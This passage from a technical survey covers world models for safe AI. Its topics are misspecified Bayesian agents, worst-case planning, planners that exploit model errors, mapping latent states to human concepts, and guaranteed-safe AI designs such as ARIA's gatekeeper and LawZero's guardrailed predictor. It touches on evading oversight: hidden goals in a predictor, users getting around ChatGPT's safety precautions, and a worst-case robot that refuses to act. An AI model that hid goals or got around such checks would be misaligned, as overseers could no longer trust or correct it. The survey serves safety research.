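in favour of 0.4. The agent is 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis and misses a pattern that would let it predict every flip.

The update is correct. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and 0.4 is closer than 0.7 to the true share of heads. The resulting predictions have a log loss of about 103 bits after 100 flips, slightly worse than the 100 bits from always predicting 50%. Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses include the right one, would lose at most about 20 bits in total.

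Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 point on tails and loses 1 point on heads. The agent expects to gain 0.2 points per bet, but it breaks even if it bets on every flip. If the other person knows the pattern and offers the bet only before heads, the agent loses every time, and watching more flips makes it more confident in the belief that leads it to bet.

The agent may also keep switching between hypotheses. Suppose the sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 63 flips, the odds are about 35 million to 1 in favour of a 0.4 chance of heads. After the next 64 flips, all heads, they are about 100 million to 1 in favour of 0.7. The swings grow with every run, so high confidence does not show that the agent has finished learning.

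### Noticing the error and adding hypotheses

One response is to check whether the favoured hypothesis predicts the data well in absolute terms, but the result depends on what the designer checks. In 100 alternating flips there are 50 heads, while the hypothesis that each flip has a 0.4 chance of heads predicts about 40. That gap is only two standard deviations and could be chance. But the hypothesis also predicts that about half of all neighbouring flips will match, and none do. Under the hypothesis, the probability of no matches is about 2 × 10⁻³¹.

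Once a check has failed, the designer or the system can add hypotheses. Suppose the model had also included "each flip differs from the last with probability 0.99", with a starting probability of one in a million. After 20 flips, this hypothesis would have become more probable than the other two combined. A model with a broad class of hypotheses, including a few that are unlikely but structurally different, can therefore correct itself quickly. Two practical ways to add such hypotheses are to have a language model write programs and to have a learner invent predicates.

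Most recent work on planning adds data instead. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly retrains a model on corrected versions of the trajectories its planner produces. *SAFER* (2026), a planning system for self-driving cars, has an expert annotate staged failures and refits the model on the states the planner reaches. Both methods help if the network could represent the right behaviour but had not seen it. If the model's state cannot represent a housemate who empties the kettle, more recordings of the kettle will only improve the estimate of how often it is unexpectedly empty.

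Surprise also comes too late to prevent some harms. If a robot discovers an unknown type of floor by spilling hot oil, someone may already be hurt.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

Another response is to use a robust Markov decision process, which gives each state and action a set of possible transition distributions instead of assuming that a single one is correct. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these sets.

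Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, generalise this idea to learning. Each of their hypotheses assigns to every action a convex set Ψ of probability distributions over what may happen. The value of a function f, such as a reward, is

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

They give the example of a robot that cleans and cooks among people. Fixed probabilities can describe how objects move, but the robot may need a set to describe people's behaviour, because people react to the robot in ways that are hard to predict.

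The robot in the earlier kettle example earns 1 point for switching on a kettle with water and loses 10 for an empty one. After two "heavy" readings, it puts the probability of water at 0.95, so switching on has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If a housemate may have emptied the kettle since the last reading, with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.2, the worst-case probability of water is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the expected score falls to 0.76 − 0.24 × 10 = −1.64. The robot should therefore lift the kettle again before switching it on. It can decide this without guessing where in that range the probability lies.

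Appel and Kosoy prove that agents can learn under such hypotheses. They measure an agent's shortfall against the reward it could guarantee if it knew the right set. In one setting, with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the total shortfall is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The algorithm takes too much computation to be practical.

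Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making built on such sets. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor and Vanessa argued that an agent that cannot learn its whole environment may still learn some of its properties. For example, the hypothesis "every other flip is heads" is the set of all distributions with that property, with no restriction on the remaining flips. The agent can assign ordinary probabilities to several such hypotheses and assume the worst only within each.

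Updating a set requires some care. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It cannot assign probabilities to two possible reward rules:

- Under the first rule, it earns 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- Under the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

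The agent plans to say "tails" when the coin shows tails. If it also says "tails" when the coin shows heads, its average reward is 0.5 under the first rule and 0.75 under the second, so it is guaranteed an average of at least 0.5. If it says "heads" instead, the averages are 1 and 0.25, so it is guaranteed only 0.25. Once the coin has landed on heads, each answer has a worst case of 0, and an agent that considered only the present would be indifferent between them. Infra-Bayesian updating also counts the part of the average reward that comes from tails, the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.5 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second, so the agent still says "tails".

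### The price of assuming the worst

A worst-case agent may never act. Suppose the housemate can also empty the kettle between the last lift and the switch, again with a probability of up to 0.2. Even if the robot is certain the kettle contains water when it lifts it, switching it on is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 in the worst case, so the robot never boils water. If the true probability is 0.001, the robot gives up almost a full point each time.

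The robot can justify boiling water by narrowing the set of probabilities it considers possible. Boiling becomes worthwhile once the housemate's probability of emptying the kettle is known to be below 1/11. If that probability is constant, the robot can establish this with 95% confidence by checking the kettle 32 times and never finding it emptied. It can make these checks without boiling anything, whereas a robot that refuses to cross a floor never learns how slippery the floor is. If the housemate might change habits at any time, past checks can't rule out a higher probability now.

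Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner for simple decisions and measured this loss in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent repeatedly chose between two options. One gave 1 point with probability 0.7, and the other gave 1 point with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better option sometimes took away 1,000 points. Each Bayesian agent started with an estimate of the probability that it was in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent had no such estimate. An agent's regret is the expected reward it gave up compared with the best policy.

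| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was about 100 times as high as the Bayesian agent's. Its regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse option 99 times. Whether the extra regret is acceptable depends on the size of the possible disaster and on how much the designer trusts the 1% estimate.

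However, the experiment does not test what happens when the true hypothesis is missing. The Bayesian agent that did badly included risky worlds in its hypotheses but gave them too little probability. A worst-case agent whose set contained only safe worlds would have fallen into the same trap. Sets make it easier to include the truth because they can leave people's behaviour unspecified, but the designer still has to make the set wide enough.

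### How planners find a model's errors

A planner makes a wrong model more dangerous because it picks the plan that looks best, and the more plans it compares, the more the model is likely to have overrated the one it picks. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the model's scoring errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will then look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 will look about 3.2 points better.

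*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. The paper proves that, when the agent can choose from all policies that involve some randomness, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good in the model or in the real environment. This remains true if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

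The theorem counts even tiny reversals, so it does not mean that every model is dangerous. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's probability for any event at the next step and the true one, and let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will accept. Such reversals cannot occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

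H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the model's error a hundredfold, to δ = 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps. The bound covers the worst case for finite, fully observed environments, so many models will allow longer plans, but δ alone is not enough to identify them.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured exploitation by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of search. The planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences per round and centres the next round on the best 30. When it used the DINO-WM world model to plan movement between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though their predicted scores kept improving. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

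The problem was common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The model's own predictions were little help in identifying plans that would fail. On the two-room task, Tian and colleagues found that predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones about as well as guessing (0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In all but one of the failing plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be, so a filter for unfamiliar states would have missed nearly all of them.

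In Chen's block-pushing trials, extra adjustments turned successes into failures. This fits the pattern but is weak evidence for it, because every change came from one scene. Chen lists inaccurate dynamics as only one possible cause. The distance between latents may also have been a poor measure of success. In the failure Chen illustrates, the block ended at an acceptable angle, but the robot's pusher was too far from its goal.

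More search helped in *World-in-World*, where agents used at most about 11 model runs per episode. The cross-entropy planner evaluates 9,000 sequences in 30 rounds, so it has far more chances to find an error in the model. Replanning can also hide exploitation of such errors. On the two-room task, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from where it ends up. After two plans, the agent had succeeded 88% of the time. Replanning works when the first failure does no lasting damage.

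### Penalties and consistency checks

Pessimistic planning makes a plan less attractive where the model is uncertain. An influential early example is MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from a fixed set of recordings. It replaces the predicted reward r̂ with a penalised one,

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a robot expects 1 point for crossing an unfamiliar floor fast, with u = 0.5 and λ = 1, the penalised reward is 0.5. A familiar slow route worth 0.8 is then the better choice.

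*SAFER* points out that such pessimistic methods give up any improvement beyond the model's data. Some older exploration algorithms do the reverse and treat uncertain regions as promising, which lets the agent find out whether a new floor is safe. This optimism suits a robot in a simulator, but pessimism is a better fit when the same robot is working with hot oil.

The penalty also depends on the uncertainty estimate. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement between five predictors, which raised the success rate on the two-room task from 39% to 61%. The main fault was in the training data, where the stored positions showed the agent moving one unit per unit of action while the images showed it moving two. Predictors trained on the same faulty data can easily make the same wrong prediction.

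Checking plans for consistency worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the sum of the five actions between two successive predicted states. The planner then penalised plans whose actions did not add up to this estimate. Success rose to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer in the two cases they timed. Limiting actions to the range in the training data gave a success rate of only 52%, because some bad plans combine ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicts.

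The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and with one model it lowered success on block pushing from 67% to 52%. Designers should therefore measure exploitation first, which takes about 50 problems in a simulator. *CriticJEPA* (2026) also improved control by changing how a system generates and judges plans, without changing its learned dynamics.

### Do richer models give planners more to exploit?

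Better models can reduce exploitation. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned DINO-WM on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose to 82%. The same fine-tuning on the original positions hardly helped, so the improvement came from the corrections. The hard constraints in *PoE-World* also led to more successful plans.

But a lower prediction error does not guarantee less exploitation. On another two-room task, Tian and colleagues recalculated some of LeWM's internal statistics, which cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012. The share of solved problems that the planner lost rose from 7% to 10%. That increase is small and could be due to chance, but if loss were a good guide to exploitation, a fivefold drop in loss should have clearly reduced the share.

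These experiments varied a model's accuracy more than its expressiveness, and comparing different forms of state gives no clear answer either. On block pushing, the planner lost none of 46 solved problems with DINO-WM's grid of vectors and 15 of 178 with LeWM's single vector. But on the task with faulty positions, DINO-WM had the worst results.

Extra distinctions can make a model less accurate when data are limited. Suppose a robot has made 200 fast crossings, 20 on each of ten types of floor, and the true slip probability is 0.3 on all of them. A model that merges the floors will estimate this probability fairly accurately. If the model treats the floors separately, there is a 30% chance that at least one floor will have two or fewer recorded slips. The planner will then choose that floor because its estimated slip probability is 0.1 or lower, at most a third of the true value. However,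 if one floor really is safer, only the model that separates the floors can reveal it.

The designer can keep the distinction and make the estimates more cautious. For example, the model can start each floor's estimate at the average over all floors and move away from it only as evidence about that floor accumulates. The planner can also use the upper end of the plausible range for each slip probability. This range is wide for a floor with few crossings.

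Such adjustments do not cover a hazard that is missing from the model, so the robot also needs a fallback whose safety does not depend on the model's predictions. The right fallback depends on the task. A robot carrying hot oil can usually stop and call for help, but one heating oil has to turn off the cooker first.

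## Linking the state to human concepts and safety proofs

A planner, filter or fallback can prevent an outcome only if someone describes that outcome in terms the model's state can express. People describe what must not happen in everyday words, such as "no hot oil on the floor while a child is in the kitchen", but a learned world model stores its state as a list of numbers. An ontology here is the set of objects, properties and relations that a person or model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a model's state, if anything, corresponds to the things people care about.

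### One rule, two vectors

Suppose a cooking robot's latent state has two components, the oil temperature z₁ and the pan tilt z₂, both scaled so that danger begins at 1. The rule "z₁ must stay below 1" then means what a person means by "don't overheat the oil".

Suppose someone retrains the model, and the new version stores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead. Its predictions are identical, because either vector can be computed from the other. But the old rule now forbids a harmless state, with a temperature of 0.9 and a tilt of 0.3, and allows an unsafe one, with a temperature of 1.2 and a tilt of −0.4.

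The same thing can happen with any learned state. For any encoder E, transition function f and invertible matrix A, the encoder A·E(o) with the transition function A·f(A⁻¹y, a) predicts exactly as well as the original pair. Low prediction error therefore does not show what a component means. LeWM's bell-curve penalty narrows the choice of A but still allows every rotation.

Labels supply some of the missing meaning. Suppose people label 1,000 frames as "oil too hot" or "oil fine", and the oil smokes visibly in every frame where it is too hot. A readout of temperature and a readout of smoke fit these labels equally well. The two readouts differ when an extractor fan clears the smoke but the oil is still too hot, so a planner that has to keep the smoke readout low may switch on the fan instead of cooling the oil. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, calls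 this the pointers problem. Human values depend on abstract variables, but shallow functions of sensor data are much easier to specify.

A better model can also make a concept harder to find. A model that tracks oil as thousands of moving droplets may have no variable for "the oil", and someone has to decide how many droplets on the floor count as a spill.

### Reading concepts out of a learned state

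A probe is the simplest way to look for a concept, although a successful one does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. It also needs a concept that someone has already named. Sparse features can turn up others. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each latent state as a combination of many candidate directions,

z ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

and its training penalises non-zero values of fᵢ, so each state uses only a few directions. A latent of 192 numbers might have 4,000 directions, with 20 active at a time. People look at the frames that activate a direction and give it a name.

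The name given to a feature is still a guess based on examples. If a feature is active in every frame of smoking oil, it could stand for heat or for smoke, just as the labels could. A researcher can separate the two with new recordings in which the fan clears the smoke while the oil stays hot.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a fully readable world model would be enough to align an AI system, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. For example, developers could keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, with a goal stated in the concepts they found in the model. According to the essay, such models will probably be readable because a planner must be able to look up any concept in them, which favours a consistent format that researchers could decode all at once.

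It also cites evidence against this from language models. Researchers used an editing method called ROME to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention it when prompted about Rome, so its knowledge of Rome was apparently not all in one place. The essay suggests, on theoretical grounds alone, that a unified store exists but nobody has found it, or that it appears only in more capable systems.

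### Reserving variables for agreed meanings

A designer can instead decide in advance what some components mean. The robot's state might reserve c₁ for the oil's temperature and c₂ for the distance to the nearest person, with the training loss

prediction error + λ Σᵢ (cᵢ − labelᵢ)².

The rule can then refer to c₁, which keeps its meaning after retraining with the same labels. Collecting those labels may require an extra sensor during training, like the infrared camera in the wax experiment.

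If all predictions have to pass through the named variables, people can see everything the predictions depend on, but the model loses any information those variables don't capture. If the model also has unnamed components, it may store a second copy of the temperature there and use that instead of c₁. A designer can test for this by raising c₁ by hand and checking whether the model predicts smoke sooner. A variable that passes this test still has its agreed meaning only in conditions like those the labels covered.

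### Extracting a symbolic model

The most ambitious approach is to make the whole model human-readable. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes searching for the shortest description of a large and varied dataset, measuring length in a language people already understand, such as Python.

The best description may need concepts that Python lacks. The search would then have to define them, and each definition would add to the description's length. Defining a concept with an opaque neural network of a million 8-bit parameters would add eight million bits, so the search would select a chain of short definitions instead if one exists. A reader could follow that chain from familiar terms to unfamiliar ones, much as a student works through a physics textbook.

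Earlier symbolic learning systems mostly failed. The proposal attributes this to how they searched, since it is hard to move from one symbolic structure to a slightly better one. It would therefore allow any search method and require only that the output be symbolic. It assumes that the world has a short, layered description, citing as evidence that people understand complicated things by breaking them into parts. The proposal has no working system yet, and one open problem is recognising a familiar object when it appears in different parts of the data.

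Extraction can also fail because there is nothing coherent to extract, as with the transformer whose answers about gravity followed no single law. That failure is still useful to an overseer, because it shows that no specification written in terms of gravity would have fitted the network.

### Do separately trained models agree?

Ontology identification would be much easier if all capable models learned similar concepts, because work on one model would carry over to the next. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this, on the grounds that efficient concepts reflect the structure of the world more than the structure of the learner. Huh and colleagues proposed a related claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that representations become more similar as networks scale, which suggests that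 they converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

Researchers measure the similarity between two models' representations in several ways. Neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's nearest neighbours that the models share. If seven of the ten nearest are the same, the score is 0.7. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs, including inputs that are far apart.

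*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested world models directly by training DINO-WM's predictor on different frozen image encoders in five simulated environments and measuring neighbour overlap between the predictors' internal representations. With SigLIP and MAE encoders, the predictors grew more similar to a reference model based on DINOv2 in most environments. The encoders' own similarity does not explain this, since overlap was usually lower in the predictors after one epoch of training than in the encoders, and then often rose by the tenth.

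The predictor with a ResNet encoder, a convolutional network rather than a transformer, stayed different throughout. It also planned poorly, succeeding at block pushing 26% of the time against 90% for the reference model, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of architecture from those of ability. Li and colleagues also connected layers of one trained predictor to layers of another through a small adapter. Several pairs of good models could still plan when joined this way, which is stronger evidence of a shared structure than overlap alone.

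Tests on language models are less encouraging. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and only 0.612 between trained ones. A high score can therefore come from similar architectures, before the models have learned anything. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. Related concepts formed clear clusters in three of them, but true synonyms did so in only one. According to the paper, this is closer to shared statistics of the training text than to a common abstract model of the world, though the question remains open.

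The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the scores preserves the growth in neighbour overlap with model size but removes most of the growth in CKA. So larger models seem to be more alike in which inputs they place close together, but there is little evidence that their overall layouts match.

Local agreement may be enough to move labels between models. If a frame labelled "spill" has the same neighbours in an old model and a new one, the label probably applies to those neighbours in both. But a safety margin stated as a distance in latent space would need to be measured again in the new model. None of these tests covered a safety boundary, such as the difference between oil just below and just above its smoke point.

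Agreement between models also differs from agreement with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains and predicts, for example, that larger models and models trained on several kinds of data will match brain recordings better. Even a close match would not show which direction in a latent space represents "child".

### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to use such concepts once they are available. A guaranteed-safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

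- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Proofs are useful because testers can miss serious failures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof can cover every input at once, even if the AI that produced the output remains a black box.

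They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies the levels to a robot that handles hot oil.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller that imitates cooking videos |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A latent model trained on kitchen recordings |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust | A generator that gives enough weight to the textbook account of heating oil |
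| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Engineers check every rule for heating, spilling and slipping |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof links the heating rule to basic physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The software never commands a speed above a fixed limit |

Level 5 is the safest because it assumes nothing about the world, but it can only cover simple properties. It can cover a limit on commanded speed, which holds in every world, but not "no oil reaches the floor", which depends on the floor, the pan and gravity.

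Specifications and verifiers have similar scales. Specifications range from none at Level 0 to a complete encoding of everything people might want at Level 7. At Level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts. This raises the problem of ontology identification again, because a proof about "the child" is a proof about whatever the network classifies as a child. Verifiers range from no guarantee at Level 0 to a proof short enough for people to read at Level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least Level 8, where the verifier can bound how much of the state space it has left unchecked. Most latent safety filters combine a Level 1 world model with a learned failure classifier, so their guarantees fall well short of Level 8.

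### How a small error enters the guarantee

Suppose a robot takes ten steps across a floor. Its model gives each step a slip probability of 0.001, but the true probability is 0.003. Let ε be the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any event at the next step. Here ε is 0.002.

Imagine running the model and the real world side by side, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. At each step, they separate with probability at most ε, so they agree for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The real robot can fail only if the modelled robot fails or the two have separated. If the verifier proves that the model's failure probability is at most p, then

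Pr(real failure within n steps) ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

In the example, p = 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0%. The model error adds 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2.0%, so the probability of a slip is guaranteed to be at most about 3.0%. The true probability is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 2.96%, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

If the verifier proves that the modelled robot never fails, p is 0 and the formula reduces to one that Dalrymple and colleagues give, in which the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.002, this lower bound is 98% after 10 steps, 82% after 100 and 14% after 1,000.

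To keep the added risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001. If the model treats an accident as impossible, showing with 95% confidence that its true probability is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 independent trials without the accident. The bound on ε must also hold in every state the robot can reach, including unusual states that a planner steers it into because the model is wrong there. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods for learning world models with a measurable abstraction error, which could supply a value for ε. However, measurements on ordinary recordings would not cover those unusual states.

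The verifier can also use the uncertainty directly. Given that the slip probability lies between 0.001 and 0.003, it can prove the worst case of 2.96% without adding an error term. In a larger model, this lets engineers focus on the few probabilities that affect the result most.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. Dalrymple designed it to demonstrate the approach in real applications, in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a world model and a specification.

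In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems for this workflow, because general-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably gain most of the required skills anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, by Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, describes the revised plan as of May 2026, under which £18 million has moved to mathematical tools. The programme no longer counts on international agreement about gatekeepers, which has become less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead.

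ARIA wants one modelling language that can combine differential equations, random processes, software and neural networks. The language should also handle infinite state spaces, known probabilities, and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Many AI agents could work in parallel on a shared database, which would accept a theorem only with a valid proof.

For systems too complex for ordinary proofs, the programme hopes to use certificates that a neural network learns and a small program checks. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state. For a swinging pan, the number might be the energy of the swing. If that number falls at every step from every state except rest, the pan settles. Such a function can be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

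The first applications are in cybersecurity. A program's behaviour is far easier to model than a physical setting such as a kitchen, and formally verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by testers in an American military research programme, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids. Possible later applications include robots that work around people. In May 2026, the common modelling language was still a goal, and ARIA's programme ends in late 2027.

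Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to judge. The programme therefore also funds tools that show people counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools address the problem in the fan and smoke example, because a reviewer who sees a case where the two do not go together can correct the rule.

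### A predictor whose state consists of sentences

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design and gives a formal argument for its safety.

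The state consists of true-or-false statements in natural language, so "hot oil has reached the floor" is a variable from the start. The system's Predictor estimates the probability of any statement given others. Before training, contextualisation separates facts from claims. If the sentence "this pan is safe to leave unattended" appears on a website, the dataset records that it appeared there. Whether the pan is safe becomes a hidden variable whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. A user can then ask whether the pan is safe and get an answer that need not imitate what people write about pans.

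A guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent. If releasing the answer raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-odds of harm rise by 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 on that rise would withhold the answer. This comparison assumes that silence is the safe choice. If a cooking robot's pan is already smoking, doing nothing is dangerous, so the designer must choose a different default.

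Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The main theorem concerns the chance that training still produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that causes too much harm even behind the guardrail:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favours those errors. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed in practice. Tests could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

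The theorem covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not unintentional errors, human misuse or the safety of agents built on top of it. Naming the variables in English does not solve ontology identification. The design still assumes the Predictor will learn to use words as people do, including in areas with few direct observations, and the network might encode knowledge that it never expresses as a statement. The paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm.

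In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale, so Scientist AI was still under development. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining it with independent verification and operational controls. Scientist AI would estimate the risk of an action, such as installing a software patch, and other parts of the combined system would check and limit what happens.

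### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because a proof has to cover every route to the plan's goal, while the plan needs only one predictable route.

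A safety proof also applies only to the world model, which may leave out facts that matter. For example, a perfect theory of physics would not be enough for a robot to identify toxic chemicals, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues would monitor the system as it runs and hand control to a simpler backup when observations contradict the model, though dangers that the sensors miss would not trigger the backup. They would also limit how long the AI may act before someone verifies it again. Risk still accumulates over successive periods, so a time limit helps only if the system can detect problems and stop.

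Human behaviour is hard to predict, so the proposal has the model list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requires the safety proof to hold for every action in that set. If the set is too wide, the robot may refuse to act, like the worst-case kettle robot. Specifying what people want is even harder. "Harm" has disputed edge cases, and measurable substitutes can fail once a system optimises for them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of whole systems where possible. For example, a carmaker can state that a car must not hit anyone without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to people, and concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation might by itself solve alignment.

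A legible model may still predict less accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be unavoidable for human behaviour, since an accurate and readable model of a person would itself be a general AI. Predicting a set of possible outcomes avoids part of the problem, because a readable statement such as "the child may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second" can be true without being precise. The robot then has to act more cautiously, but its predictions remain correct. Designers can also combine a strictly verified model of the robot's motors with a looser model of its housemates. Outside human behaviour, describing the world may be easier than describing how to act well in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. How much accuracy a legible model would lose in a kitchen is an empirical question that the success of code-writing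 systems on small games does not settle.

### What assurance engineers ask for

Assurance engineers build the case that a system is safe enough for its intended use, drawing on analysis, testing and monitoring throughout its life. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that accurate prediction is only part of what they need, and lists what else a world model has to represent. The table presents that list as questions about a robot that carries hot oil.

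| What the evidence must cover | Question for the robot's developer |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Which facts does the safety claim rely on, such as a clean camera, and how does the robot notice when one stops being true? |
| Uncertainty | What range of slip probabilities does the data support, and for which floors? |
| Causal dependencies | How does the risk change if someone mops the floor or the lights fail? |
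| Acceptable behaviour | What may the robot do when a person is within reach? |
| Operating limits | At what speed, temperature or visibility does the claim no longer apply, and what does the robot do then? |

The causal question needs different evidence from the others. Recordings may show that accidents are common in poor light, but the developer has to know what happens when the light gets worse and everything else stays the same. Finding out requires experiments that deliberately change the lighting, or a causal model that experts have checked.

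Zou also warns that the camera software, planner, simulator, monitor and written safety case may each define acceptable risk or the system's limits differently. Suppose the simulator counts a floor as wet when it has visible puddles, while the monitor uses a moisture sensor. A damp floor without puddles then counts as dry in the simulated tests but wet in the kitchen, so the test results do not support the claim about wet floors. The developer can keep one set of labelled examples for each safety-critical word, run every component on it, and repeat the check after retraining any component.
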